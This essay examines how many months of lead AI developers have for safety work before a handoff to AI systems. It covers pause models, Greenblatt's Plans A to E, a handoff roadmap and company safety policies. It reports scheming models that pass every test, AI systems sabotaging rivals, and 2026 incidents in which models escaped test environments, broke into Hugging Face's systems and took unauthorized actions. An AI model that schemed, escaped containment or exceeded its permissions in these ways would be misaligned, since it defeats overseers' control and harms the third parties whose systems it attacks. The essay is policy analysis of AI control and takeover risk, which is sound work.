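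This minimum is optimistic, because a developer that gave all its compute to safety for the whole period could never build the final model. Gan therefore works out a policy that a developer could carry out, which he calls "learn-then-replay". The developer spends the permitted delay entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late while giving all the compute it can spare to safety.

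The policy works because compute keeps growing during the delay. Suppose the developer starts with 100 units of compute and would have used 50 for capability research. A year later it has 400 units, so the same 50 are one eighth of its compute instead of one half. The original plan's needs and the available compute grow at the same rate from then on, so one eighth remains enough. The developer can reach each stage exactly a year late and use the other seven eighths for something else.

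The table shows how productive safety research must be for different delays. The replay figures for 6 and 3 months come from applying Gan's formula with the same ceiling.

| Permitted delay | Total time | Minimum productivity for any policy | Productivity needed for learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 months | 57% of the assumed value | 69% |
| 6 months | 24 months | 72% | 91% |
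| 3 months | 21 months | 82% | 111% |

If Chinese developers kept their usual speed during a halt, a six-month lead would allow only six months of delay. Learn-then-replay would then work only if safety research were nearly as productive as Gan assumed. The research would have to be more productive than Gan assumed with a three-month lead, and about a third more productive with a one-month lead, which is closer to the gap between the leading American companies.

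Cutting the delay from 12 months to 6 raises the minimum by only a quarter, because the 18 months of development also count as time for safety research. When learn-then-replay only just meets the ceiling, about 60% of the protection comes from work done after development resumes. A developer with a short lead would therefore gain a lot from moving compute to safety throughout the takeoff, as well as from pausing. The original plan focused on the months of lead and covered compute allocation during the rest of the time in less detail.

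Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at 69% of the assumed productivity, compared with 75% for the full-speed path at the full assumed productivity. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a company choosing this or investors paying for it. If a government could rely on the full assumed productivity, the cheapest version would have the company work only on safety for 7.5 months, then use 21% of its compute for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. The risk would again be 8%, but customers would still lose about half the value of the services they would have had over two years.

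These percentages depend on inputs that Gan calls "judgments, not estimates". Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI. The 75% and the 18 months come from forecasters who say they are highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also assumes that companies follow the rules and that regulators can observe the hazard, which nobody can do at present. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which unknown matters most. A smaller full-speed risk would not change the productivity requirements in the table, since Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion.

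### Takeoff changes what a month is worth

Today a lead of a few months is a modest difference in capability. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity, so a six-month lead is about one doubling. During takeoff, the same lead could mean a much larger difference. In Gan's scenario, capability research is 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The first three months cover about 4% of the distance to the final model, the last three cover half of it, and the final month alone covers about as much as the first eleven.

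A leader that is one month ahead near the end might therefore have much more capable systems than its rival. That could help it defend itself or do safety research, but a large capability gap doesn't by itself give it time for a long pause. The rival will accelerate in the same way when it reaches the same stage, so with similar compute it will still arrive about a month later. A rival with less compute would take longer.

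The danger is also concentrated at the end, with about three quarters of the full-speed hazard coming in the last three months. The monthly hazard passes the ceiling in month 13 and reaches 1.20 by the end, a rate that would give about a 70% chance of catastrophe in a single month.

This seems to be a reason to save the lead until late in the takeoff, as Lifland and colleagues argue. They think that going too fast is riskiest then, and that a developer would by then have smarter AI systems to work on alignment and governance. According to Gan, Bostrom made a related point in 2026 with a model in which a later pause can be worth more. Karnofsky's plan to have AI systems do alignment research also depends on waiting until they are capable enough.

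Gan's basic scenario points the other way. The value of a short pause, per month, is

v = mA − w

where A is all the hazard still ahead, m is the safety knowledge gained per month and w is the hazard of standing still. As the takeoff proceeds, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the model already in operation becomes more dangerous to keep running. With the capability research compute moved to safety, v is 0.255 at the start and falls to zero by month 16.7. A three-month pause leaves a 55% risk if it begins at the start, but about 65% if it begins in month 15. After month 16.7, stopping makes things worse, because the developer would be sitting beside a very dangerous system while learning too slowly.

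The disagreement comes from two assumptions in Gan's basic scenario: that safety research doesn't become more productive as models improve, and that everything researchers learn from early models applies to later ones. He then relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause. If the productivity of safety research triples over the takeoff, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of what researchers learn becomes obsolete, the best time is month 2. With both changes, the best time is month 9, and pausing then reduces the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an early pause.

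Both changes seem likely to some degree. If the most serious faults appear only in systems near human level, as Anthropic has suggested, some early safety research will not apply to later models. And a tripling is small compared with the tenfold increase Gan assumes better models bring to capability research. If safety research sped up as much as capability research, the best date would probably be even later. But in the case Gan tested, waiting improved the result by only three percentage points, which is a small gain given the risk of waiting too long.

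That chance is considerable. Gan also calculated when a 12-month pause could begin if safety research became more productive and half of early knowledge was lost. No starting date worked at the original ceiling. With a ceiling about three times as high, the pause had to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. A company would have to recognize a window of just over two months while its systems were changing faster than ever.

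Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may reach agreement only after AI has passed more dangerous milestones. They also see a case for staying longer at lower capability levels if security is weak, because rivals would have less to steal at those levels. It may therefore be best to start using a short lead before the ideal date and to keep giving safety research plenty of compute afterwards.

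### If safety research doesn't work well enough

A more basic objection is that extra time may add very little safety at any stage. Alignment could depend on an insight that nobody finds in six months or even six years. Researchers might also produce methods that work in tests but fail in more capable systems, so the work would seem productive until the methods were needed. Bostrom assumed that a developer with six months for control work would already know what it had to build.

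If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe, because the developer makes the same capability gains but spends longer running dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute delays the final model by a year and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use older AI models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the models in operation are most dangerous.

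A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if the research is useless, because compute accumulates during the pause and the developer then moves through the dangerous levels more quickly. Gan assumes that moving twice as fast for half as long carries the same danger from new models. If moving faster is more dangerous than that, and there are good reasons to think so, the pause could increase the risk.

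Amodei thinks current models have already made safety research much more productive. Gan finds this encouraging but notes that it doesn't give regulators a figure to plan with. The most useful evidence would show how much particular safety methods reduce dangerous behavior and whether they still work on the next generation of models. Developers can start collecting this evidence now, without giving up any lead, and use it to determine whether a few months would be enough.

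A few months of lead may well not be enough. Gan calculated how long a delay it would take to stay under a ceiling by slowing development and moving the freed compute to safety. The delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could gain about a year by slowing down on its own, and that only an international agreement could gain several years.

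## How much lead time do current safety plans assume?

Current plans for avoiding an AI takeover assume anything from one month to ten years for safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted them by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, described five situations, each with less will than the one before:

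- Plan A: governments cooperate internationally and gain about ten years, enough for extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years of lead and devotes it to safety.
- Plan C: the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months.
- Plan D: the company's leaders offer almost no support, and a small team inside it does what it can with a little compute.
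- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the most useful work is building political will.

Plans C and D both lead to a handoff, when a developer lets AI systems take over safety research and manage further AI development. Greenblatt expected a Plan C handoff to be quick and possibly "janky". In Plan D, the small team tries to get useful research out of the company's models and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe.

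Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Lifland and colleagues also used 75% for a full-speed takeoff, but Greenblatt and Lifland have worked together, so their agreement adds little evidence. How much effort a plan deserves also depends on how likely its conditions are. After weighing both risk and likelihood, Greenblatt concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which gives the staff and leaders of AI companies much responsibility.

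Plan C is the closest to the original hope that a careful company would use its lead for safety work. The company in Greenblatt's plan has about as much time as the leader in Bostrom's scenario, but it still has to find a method of control and will probably need its own AI systems to help.

### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

The fullest account of Plan C is the alignment roadmap, published in July 2026 as a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready. The roadmap, which Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, covers what a company should do if governments don't secure that delay. They describe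 it as a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to a finished plan.

Current safety plans assume that a responsible company is in the lead and that American or foreign rivals will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. They also assume that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but lean towards going ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave much less reasonably.

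The roadmap has four phases:

1. Preparation has already begun. It lasts until AI roughly triples the effective labour going into AI research. Until then, models are too weak to be a major threat or to transform safety research.
2. In the mitigation and elicitation phase, models are capable enough that scheming, or secretly working against their developers, becomes a serious danger. The company restricts and monitors them while getting as much safety research out of them as it can.
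3. In the pause, the company stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on making its models fit for a handoff.
4. After the handoff, AI systems run the project, and the people in the company no longer need an overall strategy.

The pause starts at a capability level that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, short for minimum handoff. A model at this level is capable enough to automate both AI research and ongoing AI safety work, perhaps after extra training in a few narrow skills. The definition covers only capability, so a model can reach Min-H while badly misaligned. The company pauses to check whether the model is misaligned and, if so, to fix it.

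### Why the pause comes late

The main reason to wait is that better models do more safety research per month. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that when AI makes AI research r times as fast, it makes safety research r<sup>0.6</sup> times as fast. Safety research gains less because much of it is conceptual and hard to check, and training works best on tasks with checkable answers. A threefold speed-up of AI research would make safety research 1.9 times as fast, and a fifteenfold speed-up would make it 5.1 times as fast.

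Larsen guessed that AI research would be between 5 and 100 times as fast at Min-H. By the same formula, safety research would be 2.6 to 16 times as fast, so a three-month pause would yield as much safety research as eight months to four years of unassisted work. The top of that range is probably too high, since Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind as models improve. Even eight months is well over twice what a company would get from a three-month pause before AI could help. Researchers would also have the kind of system they need to study.

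The argument only works if the company can get to Min-H safely. Another natural place to stop, possibly earlier, is the point where the company might lose control of its next model. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control before Min-H to save time for the handoff. With a large lead, a company could stop at both points, but they think that is unlikely in Plan C. A short lead therefore makes the pause shorter and the approach to it more dangerous. Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that accepting this risk is worth it, because even in the case where waiting helped, it reduced the risk by only three percentage points.

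The roadmap makes an exception for weak security. If China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, the United States gives up almost nothing by slowing down early, and American companies could move at the pace China would manage on its own.

Much of the work during the pause is testing. Researchers build tests of how well a model handles the tasks it would face after a handoff, train the model to do better, and hold back some tests to check that the improvement is real. A scheming model could behave well in every test, so they also need methods for preventing scheming. They develop these methods on models deliberately given similar faults, and hope the methods also work on real schemers.

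All of this takes repeated attempts, and Greenblatt and Larsen list slow iteration as one way the plan could fail. If a round of training and testing took a month, a four-month pause would allow four rounds. Running more rounds at once would help, but researchers couldn't use the results of one round to design another running at the same time.

### What has to be left for after the handoff

The company must save some of its lead for after the pause. Once AI systems are in charge, they still have to build more capable successors and make sure those are safe too, while rivals keep advancing. The roadmap describes four ways this could end well. The AI systems could find an alignment method that takes so little extra work that rivals adopt it, stay ahead of everyone until the danger has passed, help bring about regulation that restrains rivals, or sabotage rivals. If alignment continues to require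 a lot of extra work, reckless rivals will refuse to do it, and a leader that does it may be overtaken.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt wrote with Julian Stastny in 2026, tries to estimate how many months of lead are needed to stay safe after a handoff to AI systems. They guess that if the handoff starts well, the AI systems have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though they put a question mark after the 90%.

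A month could allow a lot of work. Greenblatt and Stastny think such systems might run more than 30 times as fast as people, so each of a great many copies could do two and a half years of thinking in that time. The systems might also gain more time by helping to negotiate with rivals or by giving rivals better safety methods.

If a company with a 12-month lead sets aside one month, it has up to 11 months for its pause. With a three-month lead it has up to two months, and with a one-month lead it has none. A company at the bottom of the roadmap's range would therefore have to choose between making the handoff with little preparation and leaving the AI systems no time to do their work. Redwood Research expects that nobody will know how much time to reserve when the decision comes, so the company will have to guess.

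The need for a reserve is also a reason to hand off to the weakest models that can do the job. Training a stronger model uses up lead, and that model is harder to oversee and probably more likely to scheme. A company that delays the handoff can end up with so little time left that only a stronger model could finish the work, and training that model leaves it with even less.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to err by raising capability too quickly and postponing the handoff because keeping people in charge feels safer. AI systems would then take over gradually as people became too slow to follow the work, without anyone deciding that the systems were ready.

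### What its authors expect to happen

Greenblatt and Larsen write that misaligned AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan they recommend. Its probability could still be below one half, since there are several other possible outcomes. Shlegeris had called even a 10 to 20 per cent risk from a broadly similar plan totally unacceptable.

Greenblatt and Larsen are pessimistic because the plan makes the best use of a few months of lead time without assuming that a few months are enough. When a rival is close behind, the company will sometimes go ahead despite substantial risk because it believes the rival would be worse. It may not know how large the risk is. Greenblatt and Larsen want safety teams to prepare for a future in which a company repeatedly catches its models misbehaving and keeps using them even though they are probably scheming.

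A short lead also rules out slower alternatives such as whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer so that people could work at the speed of AI. The roadmap very tentatively estimates that a huge effort with powerful AI could achieve this in three to five years. Such an effort would be very hard even in Plan B and close to hopeless in Plan C.

The plan is less bleak if AI systems can help extend the lead before the handoff. They could develop ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, or demonstrate dangers in ways that persuade governments to act. Greenblatt and Larsen treat this as a high priority throughout, since a company that starts in Plan C may be able to move to a better plan. Many of these uses need models much more capable than those at the start of the second phase, so the help may come late.

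### Letting a rival pass

A responsible company could also stop raising capability and let itself be overtaken, an option the roadmap calls "self immolation". It could then put all its resources into safety research and preparation for a handoff, and give the results to whichever company took the lead. Sacrificing its position would also give governments and rivals credible evidence that it believed its own warnings.

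The obvious objection to giving up the lead is that the new leader might ignore the safety research or apply it badly. A careful company that stayed in front could at least ensure that one developer used it. Greenblatt and Larsen take this objection seriously but warn that it may be self-serving, since a company that wanted to keep racing would say the same thing. They think it quite plausible that giving up the lead will look obviously right in hindsight, even if other developers simply carried on. They also think a company is very unlikely to do so, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

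This option's one practical advantage over the rest of the roadmap is that it doesn't require a lead. A company level with its nearest rival could do it now. But the benefit depends almost entirely on whether the rival uses the finished safety method. The rival might adopt one that adds little overhead but not one that slows its models down.

### The leads in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of a race to superintelligence, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The best Chinese developer is about six months behind in mid-2026.

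In the scenario discussed in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Chinese developers stay only three to six months behind American ones. Many readers expected a larger gap, since the United States had about five times as much compute as China. *Why America Wins* explains that a lead depends on how much compute a single project has, and both countries divide theirs among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China keeps the gap small by starting to pool its compute in 2026 and putting 10% of the world's total into one national effort.

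China then steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by August it is two months behind. That is a large gap in capability, because OpenBrain's AI systems made its algorithmic research 10 times as fast in June and 25 times as fast in August, so two months equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. But OpenBrain still has only two months for safety work, and the White House wants to win the race rather than use up the lead.

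*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down. In the slowdown, the government merges the leading American projects, which gives OpenBrain more compute and removes its domestic rivals. Outside researchers join the alignment work, and the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Even in this hopeful version, the state has to enlarge and protect the company's lead before the company can use it for safety work.

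The forecast of a six-month gap for China was good, since it is well within the range that evaluators measured in 2026. The forecast for OpenBrain's competitors was less accurate, because OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level for much of that year.

When AI companies write about lead time, they often focus on the national lead. Anthropic, in an essay describing two scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules or use the best models for repression at scale. It says the task now is largely to avoid squandering the advantage that the United States and its allies already have. Anthropic is arguing for keeping a lead, whereas Plan C needs a company that is prepared to use up its lead on safety work. The national lead would have to be long to serve both purposes.

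### The assumptions beside the measurements

The table sets the time each plan or scenario assumes beside the nearest comparable gap in late 2026.

| Plan or scenario | Time assumed | Where the time comes from | Comparable gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's healthy lead (2024) | 1 to 2 years | US lead over China | 3 to 8 months |
| *AI 2027*, rival companies | 3 to 9 months | Leading company's lead over the others | Weeks |
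| *AI 2027*, China in mid-2026 | About 6 months | US lead over China | 3 to 8 months |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | About 10 years | International cooperation | Does not depend on a lead |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1 to 3 years | Lead secured by the US government | 3 to 8 months |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2 to 9 months | Leading company's own lead | Weeks |
| Greenblatt, Plan D | No set period | A small team's share of compute | Does not depend on a lead |
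| AI 2040, main scenario | About 10 years | US and Chinese governments | Does not depend on a lead |
| AI 2040, alignment roadmap | 1 to 12 months | Leading company's own lead | Weeks |
| Redwood Research, after the handoff | About 1 month | What remains of the leading company's lead | Weeks |

Plans that rely on a single company's lead are now the hardest to carry out. Plan C needs at least two months, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can count on being that far ahead of the other. The roadmap's lower limit of one month is closer to the actual lead, but it leaves no time for the pause once the company has set aside a reserve. Plan B needs at least one year, which is longer than the present American lead, so the government would have to extend that lead before anyone could use it.

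The United States still has the months of lead over China that Plan C assumes. Greenblatt and Larsen also apply the roadmap to a case in which the US government is worried enough to regulate its companies as tightly as it can without losing to China. A three-to-eight-month lead, less one month in reserve, would then leave two to seven months for a pause. On present evidence this version of Plan C is more realistic, but it loses the plan's main attraction, which was that a careful company could act without waiting for a government.

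### From spending a lead to gaining years

Safety plans now assume less lead time. Aschenbrenner hoped for a year or two, while the roadmap divides a few months between a pause and a reserve. It also raises the concern that researchers may not be able to test and retrain fast enough.

People who want the risk to be low have mostly stopped relying on a lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both AI 2027 and AI 2040, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026 that alignment is probably solvable but not in three months, according to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He wants about a decade of slower and more open development, which no company's lead could provide. Greenblatt's lowest risk estimate is also for the plan that allows ten years.

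Some people close to the project think ten years is too short. In a public discussion of the scenario with the AI Futures Project, a contributor from Lightcone preferred either a stricter plan that aims to gain more than 25 years or a version that relies on heavily restricting the compute supply. The contributor thought the restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo's group considers the stricter plan a serious proposal that might be better than its own.

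These people disagree about how quickly the chance of success rises with time. The more alignment depends on ideas nobody has had yet, the less it matters whether a lead is two months or nine.

### Could a few months be enough?

The best argument that a short lead could be enough is that people only need to use it to build AI systems trustworthy enough to finish solving alignment, rather than solve it all themselves. Redwood Research sets out this argument in detail. If the first systems to take over this work are sufficiently well aligned and have good judgement, they will make their successors better in both respects, and small faults will shrink from one generation to the next. The first systems wouldn't need to be perfect or far more capable than people, and matching the best human safety researchers in skill and judgement might be enough.

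This is compatible with Kokotajlo's view that three months is too little time for alignment, because the systems would have the equivalent of far more than three months of human-speed work to spend on it and could continue after the handoff. AI companies also have commercial reasons to do some of the preparation, because customers want models that handle difficult, open-ended work reliably.

Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this self-correcting process exists. They are less sure how hard it is to start, and their 90% estimate applies only once it has started. They set scheming aside for most of the argument, although they think avoiding it is a large part of the difficulty. A system that only pretended to be trustworthy would pass its own aims to its successors after people had stopped checking.

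There may also be no suitable system. The argument requires a model that can do everything a handoff involves but isn't so capable that nobody can oversee it. A model that learned new subjects as efficiently as the best human experts could quickly surpass them by studying far more material than any person can. If a handoff requires such efficient learning, the first model ready for it may already be too powerful to test safely. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively think a handoff doesn't require this.

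They don't recommend a rushed handoff if there is any alternative, because it "poses huge risks" and more time would be much better. They also think people would need at least a few months beforehand to make a handoff safe, because people can't read and check research faster than they do now. With one more month for the AI systems afterwards, the total is perhaps four months or more. The American lead over China may be long enough for that, but OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to stop to use it.

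## Have leading developers given up any of their lead for safety?

The plan needs a leader willing to slow down when its systems become dangerous. For years the only evidence of that willingness was companies' written promises. Better evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began pausing some of their work for weeks at a time. By then both companies had weakened their written promises by making them depend on how careful their rivals are.

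### What the written policies say about rivals

The leading developers' safety policies name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. But if another company develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for that capability.

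OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's blog post about the revision, listed the same conditions but first stated the exception more bluntly: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked this line, among other points.

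A company could meet these conditions quite easily, even though they look strict. Once one dangerous system is available to everybody, a second adds little to the overall risk, and it is easy to be more protective than a rival that has hardly any safeguards. Such a rival may already exist. In September 2026, Z.ai published the weights of a model that could build cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which is close to the case OpenAI described. OpenAI did not treat the exception as a reason to relax its own safeguards against hacking, which it was tightening at the time.

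Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI had not worked out in detail what a Critical model would require. It wrote in 2025 that it had no such model and expected to update its safety framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

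Anthropic began with a firmer commitment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024, it revised the policy to say it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later.

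In February 2026 Anthropic went further and walked back its pledge to pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Anthropic explained in the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would no longer be able to study safety.

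The February policy retained a narrower promise that Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to the original plan, written as a company rule, so the commitment weakens as the lead shrinks. If Anthropic were level with its nearest rival, the policy would not commit it to a delay, however dangerous its models were.

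In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

These promises are weakest when rivals are careless, which is the situation the plan was meant for. There is still a fair argument for their wording, since giving up a lead protects nobody if it changes nothing.

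### From days to weeks

The table lists delays that Anthropic and OpenAI have made public.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Days | Fear that it could help make bioweapons |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | About two months, until a safer version | Hacking ability |
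| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Its models had broken into another company's systems |
| July and August 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Its models had taken unauthorized actions |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Part of the month | An agent had escaped a training environment |
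| November 2026 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment |

In the earliest case, Anthropic delayed a release by a few days despite pressure to ship quickly. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due out, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might be able to help someone build a bioweapon. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. The testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, but Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a delay that Amodei called "painful".

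He did choose better tests over an earlier release. But the industry was under pressure to do the opposite. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's revised framework came out shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI had waited 218 days between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, when it had no close rival.

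Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April 2026 lasted much longer. Anthropic released a safer model of the same class to the public in June, and its employee Dianne Penn told Axios at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic gave up sales during those two months, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. But the delay didn't necessarily slow Anthropic's research, because its staff had been using the model since February and could still use it to build the next one.

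The pauses of summer 2026 slowed research. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring, which continues after the pause, also uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

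OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), which also gives some idea of what the delay achieved. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the fault that had caused the incident, but OpenAI credited several long-running lines of alignment work, so the few weeks of delay can explain only part of it.

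On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that after incidents in July the company stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Reassigned teams had to meet security targets before returning to their old jobs. Some of these measures had probably begun before Anthropic made its argument about guardrails.

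Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a training pause. This implies that Google had announced nothing comparable by then.

All the summer pauses followed accidents. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair its systems, whatever it thinks about alignment. The pauses are still evidence that managers will halt valuable training runs, which many people had doubted, but they are weaker evidence that a company would halt one because of a danger it had only predicted.

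OpenAI paused again in September, after another escape. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company said this had come "at a real competitive cost" in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November. That cost is hard to see from outside. By 23 October both companies had finished their summer pauses, and their best models shared the top score on Epoch AI's index. Neither had lost much ground to the other, because they had slowed down in roughly the same weeks.

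### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is the first of these pauses in training that did not follow an accident. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that Anthropic wanted its next generation of models to meet a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then offer (passage quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

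*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, alongside the training delay, Anthropic paused model launches and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait longer. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

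Amodei's essay also explains why he thinks Anthropic should be at the front. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that some responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to copy it. He says this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it.

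In this argument, a leader needs influence over its rivals, which it can use without stopping. The original plan instead relied on the leader having enough time ahead of its rivals to stop. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives a company more force to pull others up, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", a difficulty critics have raised since Anthropic's founding. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

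In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company which races to superintelligence in order to set an example leads others to copy both the racing and the example. He considers Anthropic's standards far too low to justify this. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent, though less powerfully, for companies that aren't leading. If a company in second place can already improve its rivals' behavior, the case for being first depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the extra speed. Amodei estimates neither. Some of the safety researchers who broke with Anthropic in 2026 think the speed has mattered more, and Nolan reports their charge that the company has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

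Amodei argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By 2026 measurements, OpenAI and Anthropic are usually only weeks apart, which makes his case stronger.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind it. One morning's price is weak evidence, particularly since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But the rise counts against the common assumption that shareholders will always punish a company for caution.

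Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time and compute on their later training anyway. Another answered that faking such a public announcement would be dangerous, because someone inside the company would probably expose it. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they may be able to settle the question, but everyone else has to rely on Amodei's account.

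### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the announcement's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a median estimate that the pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. He thinks the model underestimates the effect, but not by much.

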